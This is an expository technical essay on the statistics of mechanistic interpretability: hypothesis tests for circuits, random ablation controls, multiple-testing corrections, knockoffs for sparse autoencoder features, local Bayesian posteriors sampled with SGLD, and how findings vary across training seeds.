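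Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of what it recommends. Shi and colleagues applied them to the IOI and year-completion circuits in GPT-2 small and to two circuits in small attention-only transformers. One of those two performs induction, or continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the documentation of a Python function.

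The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share and 50%, and its reference distribution is a binomial with a true share of 60%, the upper limit of that range.

The independence test compares the full model's scores with those of the model with the circuit removed. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are unrelated across prompts, as they should be if the circuit alone performs the task. The test measures association with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects curved relationships. Shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts many times gives the reference distribution.

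The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge, the statistic is based on how much deleting it changes the circuit's score. To see how much deleting an irrelevant edge would change the score, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and delete one of the new edges, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge matters more than 90% of these random edges. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges.

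The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits, built from random paths between the model's input and output. The null hypothesis is that the circuit would beat at most 90% of such circuits. The test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the circuit beats at least 96 of the 100, a threshold that comes from the binomial distribution.

The partial necessity test works the same way, but compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing each random circuit. Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits either from the rest of the model or from the whole model.

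| Test | Induction | IOI | Year completion | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model) | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence | Pass (p = 0.67) | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail (p < 0.001) | Fail (p = 0.01) |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |
| Sufficiency: size of the random circuits it beats, as a share of the model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
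| Partial necessity, against the rest of the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Shi and colleagues count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but in an appendix they count it as a failure and report that fewer than half its edges differed significantly from random ones. The IOI and year-completion circuits failed the minimality test by a large margin. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the year-completion circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. They also tested two circuits compiled from programs, where the right answer is known, and both passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

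### A pass can mean too little data

A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests when the data fail to reject a null hypothesis that favours it, so passing is easier with less data. Suppose a circuit really beats the full model on only 24% of prompts, the figure for IOI. It would pass the equivalence test 73% of the time with 10 prompts and about 4% of the time with 100.

The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of only 40 sequences. The p-value of 0.67 could mean that the rest of the model contributes nothing, or that 40 sequences are too few to detect what it contributes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real failure.

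The minimality test's correction for multiple edges also favours the circuit, because the more edges a circuit has, the stronger the evidence needed to call any one of them unnecessary. The cutoff is 0.05 divided by the number of edges, which is about 0.008 for the six edges of the induction circuit and about 0.00005 for the 963 edges of the IOI circuit.

More data create the opposite problem for the equivalence test, because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.001 below the model's on every prompt would fail, even though the gap is too small to matter. A circuit could also be far off on every prompt and still pass, as long as it was too high on half of them and too low on the rest.

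To show equivalence, the data would have to rule out both a circuit win share below 40% and one above 60%. Even if the circuit and the model were perfectly matched, the test would need about 214 independent prompts to have an 80% chance of showing this. A tie of 20 wins each on 40 prompts would not be enough.

### Which random circuits?

For the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, a circuit passes only if the data reject the null, so a small sample can't help it pass, but the choice of random circuits can. If edges were drawn independently, a random circuit containing 90% of the model would lack about 96 of the IOI circuit's 963 edges, but it would contain all six edges of the induction circuit about half the time. A small circuit can therefore do worse against these random circuits simply because they often include it.

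Random circuits can score above zero on faithfulness. *Query Circuits* (2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2, so a score of 0.2 there would be unremarkable.

Mahale measured how often two analyses lead to different statements about a circuit. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones, which suggests that discovered circuits are more stable than chance. Over all sizes, the order reversed, with 73% for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones. That comparison is misleading because a random set of more than 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, so it always leads to the same statement.

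Even with a suitable baseline, a circuit found by searching for faithfulness has an advantage over random circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. This rules out the idea that any set of that size would do, but a search could probably find a set that beats random ones even in a network with no distinct mechanism for the task. To test for that, a researcher would have to run the same search on null networks and compare the best circuits found there with the best from the real network.

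Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced the removed activations with activations from counterfactual prompts. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough by itself to judge it.

### How many random controls?

Researchers often use only one random control. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for induction by measuring where each head attends, then checked them by ablation. The control removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each of the same layers. This matching matters because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others.

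On the task of continuing a random pair of tokens that had appeared earlier, the intact Pythia 1B model was right 4.05% of the time. Removing the 11 heads that passed a loose screen lowered accuracy to 0%, while removing the first matched random set of heads raised it to 36.05%. Eight more random sets gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, with a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu couldn't find a consistent reason for the increases.

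A researcher who ran only one control could have concluded that removing random heads makes the model nine times as accurate (from the first set), or that random heads matter almost as much as the induction heads (from the set that gave 0.65%). Together, the nine controls are modest evidence for the circuit, since none lowered accuracy to 0%. If the 11 heads were another random set, removing them would give the lowest accuracy of the ten sets one time in ten, so p = 0.10. Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and with one control p can't be below 0.5.

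Xu recommends at least five controls if the first has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough if its effect is small. But researchers can't tell from a single control how much others would vary. In OLMo 1B, another open model, eight extra controls all fell between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the intact model's 1.00%. One control would have been fairly representative there, but researchers could only learn this by running more.

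Matching has a drawback too, because the control may remove heads that also contribute to the task. In a third model, OLMoE, removing four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. Xu suggests that those layers contain many related heads. The result is weak evidence that these four heads are special, though they may still be important.

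### Screening many heads

The problem in the dead salmon study arises whenever a researcher tests every component. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affected a behaviour and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven would appear to matter (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). *The price of knowing how a network computes* tests every pair of heads in models of the same shape. With 10,296 pairs, testing at the 5% level would give about 515 false positives if no pair had an effect.

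Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false positive across all tests to 5%. With 144 heads, an effect must be 3.58 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the 1.96 required for a single test. Testing all 10,296 pairs of those heads raises the threshold only to 4.57, so the correction is less severe than the number of tests suggests.

False discovery rate control is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, rather than the chance of any false positive. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a rate of 10%, it finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 0.10/144, and accepts the first k heads. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. A version that holds under any dependence divides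 each cutoff by about 5.5 for 144 heads.

A researcher can also screen the heads on one set of prompts and test the candidates on another. The table compares these options for an invented case in which 20 heads each have a true effect of four standard errors and the other 124 have none.

| Method | Real heads found, of 20 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Bonferroni | 13.3 | 0.04 |
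| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% rate | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| Screen on half the prompts, confirm on the other half, 5% level each time | 13.0 | 0.3 |
| Screen on all the prompts, confirm on the same number of new ones, 5% level each time | 19.2 | 0.3 |

Confirming a result on new prompts works well because it uses twice as much data. In patching experiments, researchers can often generate the extra prompts from templates. Confirmation also protects against choices that a Bonferroni correction doesn't account for, such as trying several thresholds before settling on one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds circuits from 1,000 prompts and tests them on 200 others.

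*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selects heads on one draw of prompts, then tests them on a fresh draw against random sets of the same size from the same layers. On one type of label, the intact model favoured the right answer by 0.55. With only the final set of 189 heads active at the position where the model answers, the margin was 0.89; with a random set, it was −0.64. New prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal an error that affects both draws, such as an unsuitable counterfactual.

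All these methods account only for sampling noise around a null hypothesis of zero effect, and a head's true mean effect is almost never exactly zero. If it were 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 160,000 independent prompts would put it four standard errors from zero, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction. With enough prompts, nearly every head would be statistically significant. A more useful null hypothesis is that the effect is below some minimum that would matter, say 0.05, or no larger than that of random heads in the same layer.

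### Knockoffs for SAE features

Testing SAE features is harder because there are thousands of them and many are correlated. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the original features contain.

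Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 features from Pythia-70M, kept the 512 most active and recorded them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then predicted whether each sentence was positive or negative from the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. The statistic for feature j is

W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a feature adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its knockoff and W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate of 10%, the method picks the smallest threshold t at which

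(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. At most 11 features can have been below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 10%.

The method in Enkhbayar's paper limits the expected share of false positives to 10%, but the share in a particular list could be 20%. It therefore doesn't support the statement that Enkhbayar says researchers can report, "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The result also doesn't show that the other 383 features are noise or spurious correlations, though the paper describes them that way. Some may have had effects too small to detect, and two features that carry the same information can each look unnecessary when the other is present.

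The guarantee also depends on knowing the joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed, but most SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs. One of the ten highest-ranked features was active only 5% of the time. A normally distributed knockoff would almost never be zero, so the classifier might treat the two differently even if neither predicted sentiment. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%.

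Even with perfect knockoffs, a "real" feature in this sense is one that helps to predict the label. The model may not use it or have learned it. An SAE trained on a random network could contain a feature that responds to "terrible", which would predict negative reviews and could pass the test. A researcher would still need the random-network comparison to claim that the feature reflects something the model learned, and an intervention to claim that the model uses it.

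## Can a Bayesian posterior over the weights supply error bars?

A Bayesian posterior would let a researcher say that a claim is probably true, which a confidence interval would not. But the researcher has to decide what the probabilities are about, and a mechanistic claim allows at least three choices.

| Posterior over | What is uncertain | Example of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which weights, close to the trained ones, fit the data | "Across nearby networks that fit well, this head's effect is 0.3 to 0.5" |
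| Circuits | Which set of edges carries out the task in one fixed network | "This edge is in the circuit with probability 0.9" |
| Explanations | Which algorithm or causal role accounts for the results | "These two heads act jointly with probability 0.8" |

A posterior over the weights doesn't provide error bars for the choice of circuit or the choice of explanation. Even when researchers know the weights exactly, a network can contain several faithful circuits, and several explanations can fit the same circuit.

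### Sampling weights near a trained model

A language model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate a posterior over all their possible values. Researchers instead study a local posterior, which covers only weights near the trained ones:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here w* is the vector of trained weights and L(w) is the average loss per token. The researcher chooses nβ, which sets how much the data count, and γ, which sets how strongly the weights are pulled toward w*.

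To draw weights from this distribution, most researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise,

where ε is the step size and the noise is a fresh standard normal number for each weight. The first term in the square brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of text. Successive draws resemble one another, so researchers usually run several chains.

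*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300. An ordinary Bayesian analysis of N tokens would multiply L by N, so this setting gives the data the weight of about 30 tokens, far fewer than the model saw in training. If the loss is roughly quadratic with curvature μ along some direction, the variance along it is 1/(30μ + 300), so the data affect the width more than γ does only where μ is above 10. Where the loss is flat, the standard deviation is 1/√300, or 0.058, regardless of the data.

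### A covariance as the measurement

Baker and colleagues use the local posterior to measure how a component responds to a change in the data. Suppose a share h of the training text is replaced with text from another source, such as computer code. If L′ is the loss on the new source, the loss on the mixture is

L_h = (1 − h)L + hL′.

Let φ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its posterior average is

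⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ e^(−nβL_h) ψ dw / ∫ e^(−nβL_h) ψ dw,

where ψ is the factor that keeps the weights near w*. Differentiating the numerator with respect to h multiplies the integrand by −nβ(L′ − L), and differentiating the denominator subtracts a product of averages. At h = 0 this gives

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −(⟨φ(L′ − L)⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨L′ − L⟩) = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

Estimating χ, the susceptibility, requires no retraining, because the covariance comes from draws made with the original data. For an attention head, φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights vary. Replacing L′ with the loss on one token gives a separate susceptibility for each token.

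Suppose four draws raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the token's loss exceeds the average loss by 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The covariance is 0.0225, so the susceptibility is −0.0225. It is negative because the changes to the head that raise the overall loss most also make this token less likely, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A positive value would suggest that the head suppresses the token.

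This covariance is the measurement, not its error bar. Taking a million draws would shrink a standard error towards zero, but it would only make the estimate of this covariance more precise. The susceptibility needs its own error bar, which could come from comparing independent chains or from choosing new tokens.

Bayesian influence functions use the same derivation to measure the effect of one training example. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the average of φ changes when example i gets slightly more weight in training. The answer is −Cov(ℓ_i, φ), where ℓ_i is the loss on that example and φ is usually the loss on a test example. The classical version requires inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible when some directions are flat. The covariance needs no inversion, and it approximately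 equals the classical version when the matrix is invertible and there is enough data.

An advantage of influence functions is that researchers can check them by retraining. Kreer and colleagues retrained small image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and correlated the actual losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical method. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, and they attribute this gap to the difficulty of sampling. Their error bars come from repeating the whole experiment five times, including the retraining.

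### What susceptibilities found in a small language model

Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several types of text, such as patents, emails and code. They then used principal component analysis in each layer separately to look for a few patterns that account for most of the variation.

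The main pattern was almost the same for every head. It separated word endings from word beginnings and spaces, and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that earlier ablation experiments had assigned to the induction circuit from the other eleven. If the sign for each head were random, an exact match in both layers would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance, or 1 in 1,800 allowing for a search through three patterns per layer. This is good evidence that the second pattern isn't noise. A third pattern corresponded less clearly to the heads for closing brackets.

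To check stability, they drew ten new sets of 20,000 tokens and found that the patterns varied little. The resulting error bars include variation from the choice of tokens but not from the choice of nβ, γ or step size. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood".

Susceptibilities also measure something different from ablation. For the heads and datasets compared, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when the head's output was set to zero. A posterior covariance therefore can't replace an ablation effect or serve as its error bar.

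### A direction that the data do not determine

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, illustrate flat directions with a loss that has only two parameters:

K(u, v) = (u + v)².

Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose a researcher samples (u, v) with weight

exp(−τK − γ(u² + v²)/2),

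where τ is the weight on the data, like nβ above. Let a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. Then K = 2a² and u² + v² = a² + b², so the exponent becomes

−½(4τ + γ)a² − ½γb².

The two directions, a and b, are independent and normally distributed, with variances 1/(4τ + γ) and 1/γ. More data raise τ and narrow the distribution of a, but the width of b's distribution depends only on γ, which the researcher sets.

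This matters for mechanistic claims because u and v could belong to different components. Suppose that one component contributes 1 + u to the output and another contributes 1 + v, so that the loss depends only on their total. Removing the first component lowers the output by 1 + u, and removing both lowers it by 2 + u + v. With τ = 1,000, the results are:

| γ | Standard deviation of a | Standard deviation of b | 95% interval for the effect of one component | 95% interval for the effect of both |
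|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 1.96 to 2.04 |
| 25 | 0.016 | 0.20 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 1.96 to 2.04 |

The interval for the effect of both components together is meaningful, since γ hardly changes it. The interval for one component doubles in width when the researcher cuts γ to a quarter, and a hundred times as much data would barely narrow it. Here γ mainly keeps the sampler near the trained network, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian analysis it would describe the researcher's prior beliefs about the weights.

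Even with a well-justified γ, the interval from 0.86 to 1.14 describes only how the effect of removing the first component varies among networks similar to the trained one. It doesn't express uncertainty about the trained network itself, because the researcher knows that network's weights (u = v = 0) and the effect there is exactly 1. The interval could be a useful measure of how fragile a mechanism is, but it doesn't include variation from the choice of prompts. It also can't stand in for variation across training runs, because another run could end far from w*.

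### Comparing geometry with causal effects in Pythia-1B

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. It comes from singular learning theory, the statistics of models in which different weights can give the same predictions. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights that add less than ε to the loss scales roughly like ε^λ. In the two-parameter example, these weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the data determined both parameters, λ would be 1.

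Researchers estimate λ by multiplying nβ by the average rise in loss across the draws. For the two-parameter example, the estimate is 2τ/(4τ + γ). With τ = 1,000, it is 0.49 when γ is 100, which is close to the true value, but only 0.14 when γ is 10,000. A large γ, which pulls the draws strongly towards the trained weights, can therefore hide how much the data constrain the weights.

Ji and colleagues tested whether this kind of geometry matches the findings of mechanistic interpretability. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components that Pythia-1B uses to predict closing brackets. They then compared the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLP blocks with the effects of removing them, at 154 training checkpoints.

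Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the model's predictions change when a component's weights move in each direction. They correlated changes in the trace between successive checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing the component, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median rank correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

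Much of that agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median removal effect across all components, instead of its own, still gave a correlation of 0.50. Pairing it with the removal effect of a randomly chosen other component gave 0.26. The Fisher trace therefore indicates well when causal effects change during training, but only weakly which component is responsible.

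Another measure, the gain Fisher, had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own removal effect. This close agreement is less surprising, because the gain Fisher measures how the predictions respond when the component's output is scaled up or down slightly, and removal scales that output to zero.

The error bars in this comparison came from a bootstrap over blocks of checkpoints, not from the posterior. For 88% of components, the 95% interval for the correlation with the Fisher trace was entirely above zero. These intervals measure stability within a single training run. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the estimated learning coefficient and the removal effect was 0.64 on artificial bracket sequences but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

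### Draws that go too far or not far enough

A posterior can describe a trained model's mechanism only if its draws behave like that model. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which predictions stay almost the same, with limits that included a change in accuracy of at most 2 percentage points. They ran 48 SGLD chains under each of several settings, varying a single component in most chains and the whole model in the rest.

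| Pull towards the trained weights | Typical movement, relative to the size of the weights | Chains that ended in the region | Loss on closing brackets when all weights vary (1.38 in the trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak (γ from 0.012 to 0.1) | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard (γ = 100) | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Very strong (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

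With a very weak pull, the sampled models did little better than guessing uniformly among 50,304 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.83. At the standard setting, the gradient trained the model further on the test sequences, so its loss fell below the starting value. The estimated learning coefficient was then negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions, although the true coefficient can't be negative.

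With a very strong pull, the draws stayed in the region, but the data barely affected them. The sampler was returning the prior, the bell curve the researcher had placed around w*. A 95% interval from these draws would mostly reflect the choice of γ.

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling weights from a narrow prior, discarding samples outside the region and counting those that fit better more heavily. This reweighting was reliable for only 55% of the combinations of component, checkpoint and settings they tried, and in those cases the posterior was still close to the prior. When they gave the data more influence, they calculated the result from the curvature instead of sampling.

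This dilemma may not arise in every model. They used plain SGLD on one model and one task, and didn't test the much smaller network that Baker and colleagues studied.

### Is the sampler accurate, and is it needed?

Even with suitable settings, a sampler may not draw from the intended distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual proofs that SGLD works assume the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from the minimum. This assumption fails even for deep linear networks, which just multiply their input by several matrices in turn.

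These networks make a good test, however, because their local learning coefficients can be calculated exactly. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Two samplers that adjust the step size separately for each weight were accurate over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer one of the two, RMSProp-SGLD, partly because it fails visibly when the step size is too large. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without an obvious warning.

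A sampler that passes this test can recover one property of the local posterior in one family of networks, but it may still give error bars of the wrong width for a head's effect in a language model. Even a perfect sampler wouldn't solve the problem of flat directions, because γ is part of the distribution being sampled.

Sampling might also be unnecessary. If the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, the posterior is Gaussian and researchers can calculate its properties from the curvature of the loss. Ji and colleagues tested this approximation for small changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the typical weight size. The average rise in loss it predicted differed from the actual average rise by a median of only 0.04%.

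The difference grew with larger movements, reaching 44% for one MLP block at an early checkpoint. But by then the draws for the MLP blocks no longer preserved the original network's predictions. At least for this measure, the Gaussian approximation was accurate as long as the sampled networks behaved like the original, so sampling added information mainly for networks that behaved differently. The comparison covers average losses, so it doesn't show whether a Gaussian posterior would give accurate intervals for patching effects.

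### A posterior over circuits

A posterior over circuits would keep the weights fixed and assign a probability to every possible set of edges. GPT-2 small has 2 to the power of 32,491 such sets, so a researcher would have to sample them. A more basic problem is that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each circuit, and a faithfulness score is not a probability.

A researcher could turn scores into probabilities by giving each circuit the weight

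exp(−τ(1 − faithfulness) − κ × number of edges),

where τ rewards faithfulness and κ penalises size. Consider the network with two interchangeable routes, A and B, and count each route as one edge. Circuits A, B and A + B are all 100% faithful, while the empty circuit scores 0%. With τ = 10, the probabilities are:

| Penalty per edge, κ | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 34% | 31% |
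| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

Such a posterior would show that A and B can replace each other, which a single discovered circuit doesn't show. But the probability that both are in the circuit depends entirely on κ, ranging from 2% to 31%. Testing more prompts wouldn't change this probability, since all three circuits would remain perfectly faithful. The researcher's preference for small circuits plays the same role here as γ did for the weights.

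The methods in earlier sections don't assign probabilities to circuits in this way. The closest substitute is an edge's selection frequency in the circuit bootstrap, which has a Bayesian interpretation if the selection rule keeps every edge above a threshold. With a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, if an edge appears in 84% of resamples, the posterior probability that its true effect exceeds the threshold is about 84%.

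A flat prior is a poor choice when most edges have effects near zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and an edge has a measured effect of 0.06, with a standard error of 0.01. If true effects across the network follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the posterior mean is 0.048, and the probability that the edge's true effect exceeds the threshold is 41%, compared with 84% under a flat prior. Researchers could estimate the spread of true effects from the scores of all the edges, though a normal distribution would probably fit badly because a few edges have very large effects.

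The bootstrap also gives no weight to circuits that the discovery method never returns. If routes A and B are equally faithful but the algorithm always tests A first and deletes it, B will appear in every resample and A in none. Selection frequencies can therefore reasonably substitute for a posterior over which edges pass a fixed rule, but not for one over which circuits could explain the behaviour.

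### A posterior over explanations

A posterior over explanations starts from a prior probability for each one. For the two heads that each lower the logit difference by 0.5 when patched alone, a researcher might give a 50% probability to the heads acting independently and 50% to them acting jointly.

Patching one head at a time leaves these probabilities unchanged, however many prompts the researcher uses. A posterior over explanations can therefore reveal an identification problem that a narrow confidence interval would not show. Patching both heads at once can change the probabilities. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.70, with a standard error of 0.05. That is four standard errors from the 0.5 expected if the heads act jointly and six from the 1.0 expected if they act independently. With normally distributed errors, the evidence favours the joint explanation by a factor of e¹⁰, or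 about 22,000, and its posterior probability is 99.995%.

Yet a result four standard errors from a prediction is strong evidence against that prediction too. The 99.995% probability applies only if one of the two explanations is exactly right. The true mechanism may be one the researcher didn't list, such as a later component that responds partly to each head and partly to the combination. A researcher who reports such a probability should also name the alternatives, give their prior probabilities and say how well the favoured explanation fits the data.

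## Do findings survive retraining with another seed or a move to another model?

A local posterior doesn't cover new training runs, which start from different random weights and usually use the training data in a different order. A claim about a kind of model, such as "models like GPT-2 small have name-copying heads", needs an error bar that covers those runs.

### Why prompts can't stand in for training runs

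Suppose a researcher removes a model's main name-copying head and records how far the logit difference falls. The fall varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its average varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the researcher tests S seeds on P different prompts each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(0.2²/S + 0.5²/(S × P)).

With one seed and 1,000 prompts, the standard error for the one model tested is 0.5/√1,000, or 0.016. For models of this kind, the standard error must also include the variance between seeds, 0.04, which raises it to √(0.04 + 0.00025), or about 0.20. Adding prompts cannot bring it below 0.2, but spreading the same 1,000 measurements over ten seeds lowers it to 0.065.

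| Seeds | Prompts per seed | Standard error for the models tested | Standard error for models of this kind | 95% margin for models of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.20 | Unknown |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.20 | Unknown |
| 3 | 333 | 0.016 | 0.12 | ±0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.065 | ±0.15 |
| 25 | 40 | 0.016 | 0.043 | ±0.09 |

With one seed, the margin is unknown because a single run gives no information about the spread between runs. The 0.20 in this example is an assumed value. With three seeds, the margin is again 4.30 standard errors.

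These figures also hold only if every seed gets new prompts. If all ten models get the same 100 prompts, and a prompt with a large effect in one model has an equally large effect in the others, the standard error is 0.081 instead of 0.065.

Even a precise average over seeds can be a poor guide to the effect in the next model someone trains. The average could be exactly 0.4 while the effects in single models mostly range from 0 to 0.8. A paper about a kind of model should therefore report the spread between seeds as well as the standard error of the mean.

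### Resampling seeds and examples together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. They also developed the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for seeds and test examples at once:

1. Draw 25 models from the 25, with replacement.
2. Draw a test set of the original size from the test examples, with replacement.
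3. Score each drawn model on the drawn test set, and average the scores.
4. Repeat, say 1,000 times, and use the spread of the averages as the error bar.

All the models in one repetition share the same drawn examples, so an unusually easy draw raises all their scores together, as it would in a real experiment. To test a change that can be made to any trained model, the researcher draws the same seeds for the original and changed versions, so that differences between seeds largely cancel, as differences between prompts do in patching.

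Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender preference for each of 60 occupations and the actual share of women in that occupation. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001).

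Training from scratch on the swapped text appeared to lower it again, from 0.256 to 0.192. Resampling only the seeds, which treats the 60 occupations as the whole population, gave p = 0.005 for this second improvement. Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the full analysis doesn't support the clear improvement that the seeds-only analysis suggests. The occupations contributed more uncertainty than the seeds here, so a large set of seeds can't replace test examples either.

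The multi-bootstrap's mathematical guarantee requires many seeds as well as many examples. With three seeds and plentiful examples, the 95% interval, which is the middle 95% of the resampled averages, can't extend much beyond the lowest and highest of the three seeds' effects. If effects are symmetrically distributed, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval would contain the true mean at most about 75% of the time.

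The method also requires measuring the same quantity in every model. Accuracy meets this requirement, but "the effect of head 9 in layer 9" does not, because that head may have unrelated functions in different models.

### What can correspond between two models

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because reordering the heads along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Suppose that in each of ten seeds, one randomly placed head out of 24 has an effect of 0.4 and the rest have none. Averaging over seeds by head number would give effects that average about 0.017 across heads, and the mechanism would seem not to exist.

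*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways a mechanism in one model could correspond to a mechanism in another. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has a head that copies names |
| Timing | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens of training |
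| Position | It is in layer 3, or about halfway through the network |
| Relations | It reads the output of heads that detect repeated names |
| Configuration | Its weights lie in a particular region of weight space |

A claim can hold in one of these respects and fail in another, so each needs its own error bar. For example, a paper could report the share of seeds in which the mechanism has the same function, and the spread in the training steps at which it appears. Trott regards shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and the other respects as further evidence.

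To compare what heads do in different models, a researcher first has to decide which heads to match. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads from retrained models by their attention scores. When two models process the same text, each head produces a grid of scores showing how strongly every token attends to every other. The rows and columns represent the same tokens in both grids, so the grids can be compared directly, unlike the heads' weights.

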